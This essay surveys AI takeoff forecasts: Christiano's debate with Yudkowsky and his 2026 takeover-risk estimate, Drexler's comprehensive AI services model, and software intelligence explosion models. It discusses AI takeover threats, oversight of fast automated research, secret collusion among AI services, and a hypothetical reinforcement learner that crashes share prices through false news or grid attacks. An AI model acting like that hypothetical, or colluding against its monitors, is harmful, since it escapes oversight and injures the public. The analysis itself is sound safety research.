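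These examples are single products and companies, whereas Christiano's prediction concerns a whole industry and its effect on the world economy. Online shopping as a whole grew much more smoothly than Amazon's share of it might suggest. Yudkowsky conceded that entire industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. He did not think this would matter much, because governments already forbid obvious ways to raise output, such as building more houses, and would forbid AI from building them too.

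Go was harder for Christiano to reconcile with continuous progress, because AlphaGo had improved on earlier programs so abruptly. He argued that rapid progress is easier in a field where few people have invested, and Go had gone from the work of single programmers to that of a large team at DeepMind. He expected AI to be heavily funded before a takeoff. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion a year on hardware research, and he thought the total would reach trillions. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had already tried most of the profitable ideas.

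This part of the argument is persuasive about crowding, but it is stronger against a small outsider than against a rich company at the front of the field. Yudkowsky expected AI capable of takeoff to come from a deliberate project with a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale, not as a side effect of other work. A crowded market can contain such a project.

**Thresholds.** Yudkowsky's other main objection was that self-improvement may have a threshold. He returned to the example of the nuclear reactor, where raising the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a chain reaction that dies out into one that grows. Similarly, a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by only a month, or even an hour, which would leave the economy no time to respond.

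Christiano answered that people are already improving AI, so AI will join a feedback loop that is already running, and the pace of progress will depend on people and AI together. If human researchers need about a year to make AI twice as good, AI will overtake them when it can also do so in about a year. He saw no reason why it should stay behind them until it could do so in ten seconds. I think this is the better of the two arguments wherever AI can take over research a piece at a time, but it is weaker if most of the benefit comes only once the last human step is automated.

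Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on such steps, asking whether his prediction would fail if AI sped up everything in research except journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the overall pace, including whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that he would be wrong if a human gatekeeper held the whole field back. He also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

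Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet. Christiano wanted to bet on events up to 2025, and expected AI coding assistants to start out bad and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming. But Yudkowsky also expected coding assistants to improve. They disagreed about Codex, an OpenAI program for writing code. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable when it appeared, while Christiano thought it was still almost useless. This gave them little to bet on, because they were disagreeing about how to describe one product.

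Yudkowsky said that his confident predictions were about what happens once AI is well past human level, and that the period before then could be strange in all sorts of ways. Christiano's most distinctive predictions, such as trillions of dollars going into AI research, were also some years away. Yudkowsky agreed that his own view more or less ruled those out, but he hoped to find a disagreement that could be tested sooner. A few more years of steadily improving AI would have been consistent with both views.

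Yudkowsky also asked what would follow if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere in 2025 (a structure built around a star to capture its energy). Important assumptions behind his prediction would have failed, he said, and he would no longer put much weight on it.

### Christiano's position in November 2026

Five years later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published on 16 November, Christiano gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI disempowers humanity, closer to 10% than 1% over the same year, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

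Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month helped change his view. He also cited recent findings from METR. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many other people were revising their forecasts in response to the same METR report.

Christiano called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, both for pre-training, in which a model learns from broad data, and for reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for doing tasks well. He argued that if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. "Extremely unsophisticated actors", he said, had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on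 algorithms. He thought fixing these security problems would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people shared his view.

This forecast relies on the mechanism Christiano described in 2018 and 2021. His main short-term worry was that companies were automating AI development, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into it. He had always expected his slow takeoff to end with this accelerating feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise writes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano's fear of theft also fits a takeoff with many participants, since it assumes that a leader's methods soon reach its rivals.

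The timing is much harder to reconcile with the doubling test. At 3% growth a year, world output rises by about 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and output doubled within the following year, there would have been no four-year doubling beforehand, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. His prediction could still come true if superintelligence took a few years to have its full effect on the economy and output grew by about 37% a year in the meantime. That would technically pass the test, but people would not get the economic warning before superintelligence that made the prediction useful.

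Patel raised a related difficulty by asking why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, as METR had reported. In 2021, Christiano expected that revenues would probably be in the trillions by the time AI research was attracting trillions in investment.

This is not a reversal, because Christiano had always left a substantial chance of a fast takeoff and gave superintelligence within a year only about one chance in three. He has kept his account of how AI speeds up its own development, but a large part of his forecast now falls outside the economic pattern he once thought most likely. He told Patel there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. His proposed pause carries a risk that he pointed out in 2021. If companies held back from using AI in research and then resumed with stronger systems, progress could be more abrupt.

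## Comprehensive AI services: Drexler's model

Like Christiano, Drexler (2019) starts from the research process by which people already improve AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* asks what would happen if machines took over more and more of the steps in that process. Drexler argues that AI research could become almost fully automatic, and very fast, without anyone building a machine that redesigns itself. This automated research would lead to comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a set of AI systems that each do a limited job. Together they could do any job, because some of them would build new systems on request.

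Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as a series of documents he shared between December 2016 and November 2018. He was mostly responding to discussions among AI safety researchers, and some sections answer Bostrom's *Superintelligence* directly. Those researchers usually imagined advanced AI as an AGI agent, a single general-purpose system that pursues open-ended goals and improves itself. Drexler thought this looked less and less like the AI people were building. *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, Shah's summary of the report for the AI Alignment Forum, describes its core idea as looking at the path by which people will develop advanced AI.

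### What counts as a service

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the software that recognises objects serves the software that plans the route. A service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation program's only goal is to translate the text it receives, and a more intelligent one wouldn't need another.

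Services can include agents, such as a program that drives a car to an address, and Drexler expects people to want many of them. These agents would have limited tasks and stay the same between updates, whereas an AGI agent would keep changing itself in pursuit of open-ended goals.

Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A set of services has this ability if it can build any service it lacks, such as a bridge designer when someone asks for one. The set as a whole is then general, even though no single service in it is. In a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

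Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. Each task and each service has a position in this space, stored as a long list of numbers. The system looks for the service nearest to each request. If none is close enough, the request goes to a service that builds new services. The first customer waits longer and pays more, but later customers can use the new service. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, was already matching customers to billions of products in roughly this way. Matching complex tasks to AI systems is much harder, and Drexler offers this mechanism as a plausible design that nobody had yet built at scale.

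### Learning and competence, development and use

Drexler argues that definitions of superintelligence conflate two meanings of intelligence, the ability to learn and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being good at something. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve very hard problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They train a system, then release a fixed version that can work for months without learning anything.

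Drexler similarly separates developing a system from using it. The tools that produce a translation program can stay with the developer, who can use far more computing power on them than any one translation needs. The developer can also test the finished program thoroughly, because it won't change itself after passing the tests.

Self-driving cars show a further advantage. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, their manufacturer collects as much driving experience in a day as one car would in about 274 years. The manufacturer can use all of this experience to train a better driving program, test it and send it to every car. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

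In Yudkowsky's account of a sudden takeoff, a single system learns, does AI research and acts in the world. If developers keep these functions in separate systems, AI technology can improve very quickly while each product in use stays fixed.

### Building a translation system

Drexler's favourite example of a service is language translation. The process of building a translator has seven steps:

1. **Define the task.** The system should turn text in one language into text in another. Nobody has to write a formal definition of a good translation, because the developers convey what they want through examples, a scoring rule, and limits on time and computing power.
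2. **Gather data.** Google trained its experimental translation systems on tens of millions of pairs of matching sentences. It used its own internal data for the online product.
3. **Search for an architecture.** The architecture is the layout of the neural network. By 2017 researchers had automated much of this search for translation systems.
4. **Train the network.** Training took roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A machine that cost $150,000 in 2017 could do this in about 12 days.
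5. **Test it.** The developers compare its translations with those of earlier systems and of people.
6. **Deploy it.** The same machine could translate about 10,000 sentences a second.
7. **Collect feedback.** Users' corrections and complaints go into the training of the next version.

By these figures, training takes as much computation as translating ten billion sentences. That is a lot of computation to serve one user, but little per user when spread across millions.

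A very good AI translator would need to know a lot about the world to handle chemistry textbooks, jokes, legal contracts and poems. Drexler argues that all this knowledge could serve one narrow task. He says that even a translator with superhuman knowledge would have no reason to make plans about the world, because training would reward it only for good and efficient translations. The systems of 2017 fit this argument, but they were far too weak to test it at the level of capability that worries people.

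Google also trained one network on twelve language pairs, with no more parameters (adjustable numbers) than it had used for a single pair. The results were reasonably close to those of the best single-pair systems. Drexler took this as evidence that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent of any language. The experiment also showed that one network could do work that would otherwise have needed several.

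### Recursive improvement without self-modification

Each step in building a translator is a task, so AI can provide it as a service. Suppose developers take 100 days to build a new AI product, including 40 days searching for an architecture. If they build a search tool that cuts those 40 days to 10, every later product takes 70 days, whether it is a translator, a medical scanner or a chess program.

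The search tool is also a product of this process, so its successor takes 70 days to develop instead of 100. Suppose the successor cuts the search to 5 days, and a new testing tool cuts the other work from 60 days to 35. Each new product then takes 40 days to develop, including the next version of either tool.

This is recursive improvement, because better AI is producing better AI at a rising pace. But no tool in the example rewrites itself, and each one does its job unchanged until the developers replace it. The loop can keep getting faster only if AI takes over most of the steps, including those that people find hardest to hand over. If architecture search took no time but nothing else improved, a product would still take 60 days.

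In 2019 Drexler pointed to a few steps of AI research that AI had begun to take over. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to find better network designs and training algorithms, and had automated the tuning of training settings. People still had to choose the range of designs to search in all this work, and he expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. He thought partial automation would matter long before full automation did, because it would let researchers test their ideas faster.

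### The case against needing an AGI agent

Drexler calls the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate every task in AI research. A self-improving agent would have to do the same work of inventing algorithms, designing networks, and training and testing them. Its developers would also have to make the parts work together as a single autonomous system. If someone assumes a breakthrough that would let an agent do all this, Drexler can assume that an ordinary research department has the same breakthrough.

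This argument is good if developers build general AI by assembling parts, but weaker if training one large system is easier than designing and connecting many small ones, because a single system might then acquire most of the necessary skills together.

Drexler considers an extreme version of this problem, in which general intelligence is indivisible and developers have reached the point of creating an opaque system they can't trust. As one example of what might work, he suggests that they go back to an earlier, safe copy and repeat its development with different data and goals. They would make many versions compete to produce the shortest program that could still learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation, robot control and spacecraft design. A very short program would have no room for facts about history, geography or people, and so no basis for plans against anyone. The developers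 could then train it separately for each job. This approach depends on the developers noticing the danger in time.

Drexler also argues that automated research would produce AGI agents rather than be driven by them. Before an agent could redesign itself into something dangerous, it would have to be good at building AI. Its developers could use that ability earlier, for ordinary research, and would have little reason to confine it to an autonomous agent.

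Drexler's argument requires AI to become useful for research some time before it can overpower people. If Yudkowsky is right that self-improvement could take off within an hour, developers would have no time to choose a different path. Drexler expects more warning because small successes and failures usually come before large ones. Physicists ran low-power chain reactions before anyone set off a nuclear explosion, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. On this point he is much closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky.

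Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value is more surprising. He argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. None of these jobs needs every possible skill, and a set of services could do all these jobs. The services could even share a single conversational interface, so a customer would hardly notice how many systems were at work.

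Almost by definition, an agent can't offer a service that a comprehensive set of AI services lacks, because the set includes anything useful an agent could do. But Drexler accepts that buyers also care about time, cost and human effort, and the definition doesn't settle which approach would be cheaper or more convenient. Some buyers may also want the kind of open-ended agent that he considers unnecessary. For example, one would be useful to somebody who wants to make as much money as possible without supervising the work.

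Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents, "unless actively prevented", because so many have dreamed of doing it. But he claims that economic and military competition gives them no strong practical reason to.

### Human oversight of a fast process

Drexler distinguishes three roles that people can have in AI research, in response to the common worry that competition will push them out because they slow the work down. They can participate in the research, for example by approving each new training algorithm before anyone uses it. They can guide it by judging the results and deciding where to spend computing power. They can also monitor it for signs of danger. Participation can hold up the research, but guidance and monitoring can go on alongside it.

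Drexler also distinguishes basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods and tools, which need not directly affect the outside world, so it could run quickly with few people involved. Applications do affect the world, and developing them requires more human involvement. This need not add much of a burden, because finding out what people want is already part of making a useful product.

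The separation works only while basic research stays isolated. It would fail if a research system had broad access to the internet, or if training a better algorithm required experiments on real customers. Research could also move too fast for periodic inspections. If each round of improvement took an hour, a monthly inspection would come after about 720 rounds. Drexler suggests that AI systems could help with monitoring by criticising one another's work, but he leaves the details to future researchers. Oversight doesn't slow research until the monitors find a problem, but a company that then stopped to investigate would lose time to its rivals.

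Drexler is fairly confident that people will keep control of major decisions. They will hand over control where speed matters, as in missile defence or financial trading, but long-term strategy leaves more time. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a leader several excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry could glance at the list and choose one.

### Why many services need not act as one agent

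Some AI safety researchers had assumed that a group of highly capable AI systems would in effect behave as a single agent. They drew on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

Drexler replies that the theorem implies very little about a service. A system that does nothing satisfies the conditions, and so does a translator that treats every sentence as a separate job. The theorem also applies to each system individually, not to the group. Suppose three planning systems choose among routes by majority vote. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each has consistent preferences, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no utility function can describe.

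Services can also have opposing jobs. One might propose a design while another is rewarded for finding faults in it, and a customer can consult either. Drexler argues that secret cooperation among such systems would be fragile. It is easiest when the systems are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly and can all see what the others do. Developers can make it harder by using many different systems, giving each only the information it needs and resetting them between jobs, so that one honest critic could expose the rest.

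Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals would all seek to survive, gain resources and become more intelligent. Drexler replies that these things help with long-term goals but waste effort on a task that ends in a few seconds. He writes that optimised parts of a research system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

These arguments show that a set of services need not act as one agent, but they don't rule it out, and Drexler says that unintended agent-like behaviour must be a real concern. His defence against secret cooperation also depends on real differences between the systems, so developers would lose much of that protection if they ran most of their services on copies of one foundation model.

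### Speed and centralisation

Drexler's CAIS model makes no assumption about how fast AI will take over research tasks or in what order. He writes that the feedback loops should tighten as more tasks are automated, allowing development at a pace with "no obvious limits". He also warns that failures, misuse and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect. People still often read CAIS as a model of slow takeoff, perhaps because he describes progress as incremental and services sound harmless.

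Drexler takes great speed seriously partly because of an estimate of computing power. He looked at AI systems that did narrow jobs about as well as people and calculated how much of a $150,000 machine each one used. He then guessed how much of a human brain the same job would occupy. Dividing the brain's share by the machine's share gives the number of brains' worth of work the machine could do.

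| Task | Share of the 2017 machine | Assumed share of the brain | Machine's capacity relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 10 images a second | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 times |
| Transcribing speech as someone talks | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| Translating a sentence a second | 0.01% | 1% | 100 times |

If this is right, computers were already powerful enough by 2017, and only the software was missing. Anyone who later wrote software with broad human abilities could immediately run it faster than a human brain, on hardware that a single laboratory could afford.

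The brain shares in the table are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain, gives very different answers. By its figures, the same machine would have between a ten-millionth of a brain's capacity and all of it, depending on how detailed the simulation had to be. Drexler's method seems more relevant to AI, which doesn't have to copy the brain's workings. But it covers only perception and translation, and gives little indication of how much computing power original research would need.

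Takeoff under CAIS is continuous in that it requires no sudden jump in technology. It could still be fast by Bostrom's measure if automated research took only months to go from human-level services to vastly superhuman ones. It could also last decades if some research tasks were hard to automate.

Drexler also left open who would own the services. CAIS is distributed as a technology, but one company could own all of it. AI research in 2019 was spread across many companies and universities, and he saw no technical reason why automation should end that. But he also saw pressures toward concentration, because large companies can afford more computers and can keep their best research tools to themselves. If those tools helped make even better tools, the leader could get far ahead of everyone else.

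He accepts that such a gap could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but denies that superintelligence guarantees one. For example, an AI can be extraordinarily good at hacking without dominating anybody, as long as other people have equally good AI to defend their computers.

### Description and advice

In his talk, Drexler called CAIS "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In the descriptive part, he says that AI advances through research, that AI is taking over more of this research, and that the results are systems that perform particular tasks. He also says this pattern can continue all the way to superintelligent abilities. In the prescriptive part, he recommends keeping to this pattern deliberately by separating development from use, building systems from parts that people can test, and giving those parts limited tasks.

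Drexler considers it fortunate that his forecast and his safety advice agree, since developers are more likely to follow advice that matches what they already do. However, this agreement makes some of his claims hard to interpret. He writes several times that something "will (or readily could)" happen, such as broad superintelligent services coming before superintelligent agents. If companies rushed to build agents instead, the prediction would be false, but it might still be true that services readily could have come first. The advice might even become more important, because developers would no longer be following it by default.

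### The risks that Drexler grants

Drexler acknowledges that CAIS could be dangerous. A set of services that can build anything can also build a dangerous AGI agent, which he accepts could threaten humanity's existence. Criminals and hostile governments could use advanced services to do more harm than they can now. Services that work exactly as intended could still destroy jobs, invade people's privacy or upset the military balance.

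He also worries about products that harm the people who enjoy them. When he wrote, AI was already making games more addictive and choosing messages for their appeal, whether or not they were true. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to form emotional relationships with its users and keep them talking as long as possible. Such products would be hard to regulate because customers want them.

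Another of his examples shows how little it might take to make a service dangerous. Somebody gives a reinforcement learning system full access to the internet, including other AI services, and rewards it for moving money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then make them fall by spreading false news or crashing a power grid. Each service it uses might be harmless in itself.

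Drexler's main hope is that the world would already have superintelligent services when the first AGI agents appeared. People could use these services beforehand to look for possible attacks and prepare defences, with far more resources than any attacker would have. He admits that this would need extensive surveillance and a great deal of political agreement, and he does not explain how governments would reach that agreement.

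### Predictions that could prove the model wrong

Many of Drexler's arguments rest on expectations about how developers would build AI, and later events can test these.

| What Drexler expected in 2019 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Efficient training removes skills unrelated to a system's task, so a good translation system will never plan a vehicle's route | The best translation systems can also plan routes, write software and prove theorems |
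| Training one undifferentiated system on a very wide range of tasks brings no compelling advantage | Developers get better results from one broadly trained system than from many specialised ones |
| No single general-purpose system will contain the equivalent of a world-class AI research process | One system, or many copies of it, carries out most of the research at a leading company |
| Senior leaders will keep major strategic decisions for themselves | Governments or companies routinely let AI make those decisions |
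| Superintelligent services will come before superintelligent agents | The first superintelligent system is an agent with open-ended goals |

Drexler was particularly confident that AI systems would be specialised. He wrote that it was hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. He expected separate systems for conversation and driving, even in a car that could discuss philosophy with its passengers.

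These predictions can fail separately. If one trained network became the best available translator, driver and mathematician, Drexler would have been wrong about specialisation. His account of recursive improvement would still hold if developers used that network to build its successors, with no system rewriting itself. The order in which services and agents arrive matters more for safety. If a superintelligent agent came first, people would have to face it without the AI advice and security systems that his defence depends on.

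## Rapid takeoff through automated AI research

Drexler described how AI could take over AI research step by step, but he did not estimate how fast this would happen. Several later models do, and most of them estimate how quickly a leading company's software would improve once the company had automated its own research.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published the best-known early model in 2023, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He assumed that what AI can do depends on effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute grows when companies spend more on training, when chips provide more computation per dollar and when researchers find better algorithms.

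Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value. He then simulated how long that increase would take. In the simulation, AI takes over some tasks in chip and software research, and human researchers concentrate on the rest. This speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, so the next AI can take over more tasks. Investors also spend more on AI as they see how useful it has become.

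The median result was about three years. If effective compute grew fivefold every year without any help from AI, a 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years. For the same increase to take three years, effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year on average.

Davidson was very uncertain about his median. He gave about a 25% chance that the interval would last less than a year and about a 20% chance that it would last more than ten. The figure of 10,000 was also a guess that nobody could check directly. The model is now mostly of historical interest, but it brought the economics of research into the study of takeoff. Davidson's later work concentrates on the software feedback loop.

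### How the software feedback loop works

Suppose AI can do all of a company's software research, and the company's stock of chips stays the same. Let *R* be the total research effort that has ever gone into AI software. Let *S* be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given chip. The basic model assumes that

*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to software research as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, researchers must quadruple cumulative effort to double efficiency.

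When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the research done each month is proportional to *S*. But improvements become harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. To double *S*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one. Because twice as many researchers are doing the work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

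If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates, while progress slows if *r* is below 1. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take three months.

| Returns to software research (*r*) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
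| 0.7 | 1.35 | 43 months | 160 months |

Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take less than a year if *r* is 2 and more than 13 years if *r* is 0.7. Even at 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the first three take only about a year and make the software eight times as efficient.

### How Forethought estimated r

Nobody can yet measure *r* for fully automated research, but researchers can estimate it from human research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared how fast software efficiency and research effort had grown, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers.

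Most of their estimates came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Relevance to current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Uses neural networks, but the estimate covers the cost of training them, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data a system needs, not how much computation |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied do not use neural networks |
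| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | Usually do not use neural networks |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Usually does not use neural networks |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Very rough, because job and degree numbers stand in for research effort |

Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range for *r* was 0.8 to 2.4. This range leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as giving models tools or better instructions, which might double *r*. It also leaves out new capabilities, which might double it again. After considering all this, Eth and Davidson put *r* between about 1 and 4.

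This estimate comes from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. More chips let them run more experiments and look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before. With a fixed stock of chips, they would lose both advantages, so Eth and Davidson reduced their estimate to between about 0.5 and 2. They gave a 30% to 60% chance that fully automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion if the stock of chips stayed fixed and society did not intervene.

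The history of image recognition makes an intelligence explosion plausible, but the final range depends heavily on two adjustments, one raising the estimate to account for overlooked improvements and the other lowering it to account for fixed hardware. Nobody has measured either effect well.

Later estimates are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill that gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace within about a year and a half. Like the earlier estimates, these are uncertain and come from a period of rapidly growing computing power.

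### The speed at the start

How long the first doubling takes depends on how much research AI can do when it first automates the whole process. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would rise to many millions within a few years.

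However, the first fully automated researchers might be very inefficient. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expected the computation needed to fall quickly. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guessed that automated research might shorten the doubling time to one or two months.

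Even a low *r* matters if progress starts fast. If the first doubling took one month and *r* was 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. By one rough estimate, this is similar to total AI progress in 2025, including gains from more and better chips. The gain would come when AI was already good enough to replace its own researchers.

### Retraining and ultimate limits

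The basic model assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, many improvements help only after a company has trained a new AI model, which can take three months or more.

Automated researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If they made training 30 times as efficient, they could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If the first training run takes two months and every later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. However, efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the AI more capable.

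Davidson estimated that retraining would multiply the time from automated research to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. Eth and Davidson concluded that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, but they accepted that *r* might fall below 1 if researchers had to keep shortening their training runs.

Any software explosion must also end eventually, because there is a limit to what AI can do on a fixed set of chips. As AI approached that limit, *r* would fall towards zero. Eth and Davidson thought the limit was probably far above human level. They calculated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers in 2025 were training the largest models with almost 10²⁶. If this comparison is roughly right, training could become about 100 times as efficient just by matching human learning. But estimates of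 the brain's computation are very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth.

Davidson and Tom Houlden later combined *r* with the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. Their typical software explosion is very fast, but much less extreme than the formula for *r* alone would suggest.

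### Generation time

If *r* is above 1, the basic formula gives infinite efficiency at a fixed date. With an *r* of 2 and a first doubling of three months, that date comes after a little over ten months. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, but researchers have often assumed that AI progress could follow such a curve for a long time.

Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this assumption comes partly from the choice of formula. In models where the rate of improvement is a power of the AI's current ability, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a fixed date. Under other plausible formulas, it doesn't. For example, if each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite.

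Ord's more important objection is about generation time, which includes the time needed to design an improvement, test it and build it into the AI that does the next round of research. Growth towards infinity would require generation time to fall almost to zero. Shorter training runs would reduce it, but probably not that far. A company can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same.

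Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, progress would be exponential at the speed of human research. It would accelerate as AI shortened each round of research, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. Finally, it would level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

Suppose each round of research makes AI 10% more capable. With two rounds a year, AI improves by 21% a year. If automation shortens each round to a week, AI becomes about 140 times as capable in a year, even if the rounds get no shorter after that.

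An estimate of *r* above 1 over a few years is some evidence for an explosion, but it does not show how returns will change later or how short the rounds can become. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. He adds that a speed-up could be dangerous even without an explosion, since research running ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

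### Efficiency and capability

Another problem is that the basic model treats the quality and quantity of AI researchers as interchangeable. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. Ord points out that models that track only efficiency describe a labour explosion, in which a company gets more and more researchers of the same ability.

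Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that having more researchers cannot always make up for their lack of ability. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

He therefore divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it can do on them with a given amount of computing power. A software explosion requires both to improve quickly.

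If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Tadepalli's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. At that value, AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies the company runs, and AI that can do 90% of them can raise it at most about 370-fold. With no substitution between tasks, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

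If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Even if AI can do nearly everything, there is not enough AI labour to keep accelerating progress.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, he estimates that the work AI did per unit of computing power grew about 2.5-fold each year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold. Unlike most earlier estimates of *r*, his relies mainly on the cost of running AI, since this determines how many AI researchers a company can afford.

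He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computing power, he gets a capability return of 3.45, well above what an explosion requires.

Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied his assumptions across the published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The result depended most on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion happened in none of the simulations where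 efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, but in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

The capability estimate depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty. Some short research tasks, such as choosing a promising idea, might remain hard for AI even after it can do long programming jobs. The model also includes only the computing power used to run AI researchers, not what they need for experiments and training. The efficiency return is so close to 1 that it could easily fall below 1 if either became a serious constraint.

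### Three types of intelligence explosion

Even if the software loop is weak, AI could still drive an intelligence explosion by improving chips and building more of them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill classify explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. A software intelligence explosion relies on the software loop alone. An AI-technology explosion adds the chip-design loop, and a full-stack explosion also adds the chip-production loop, including the equipment and power stations that new factories need.

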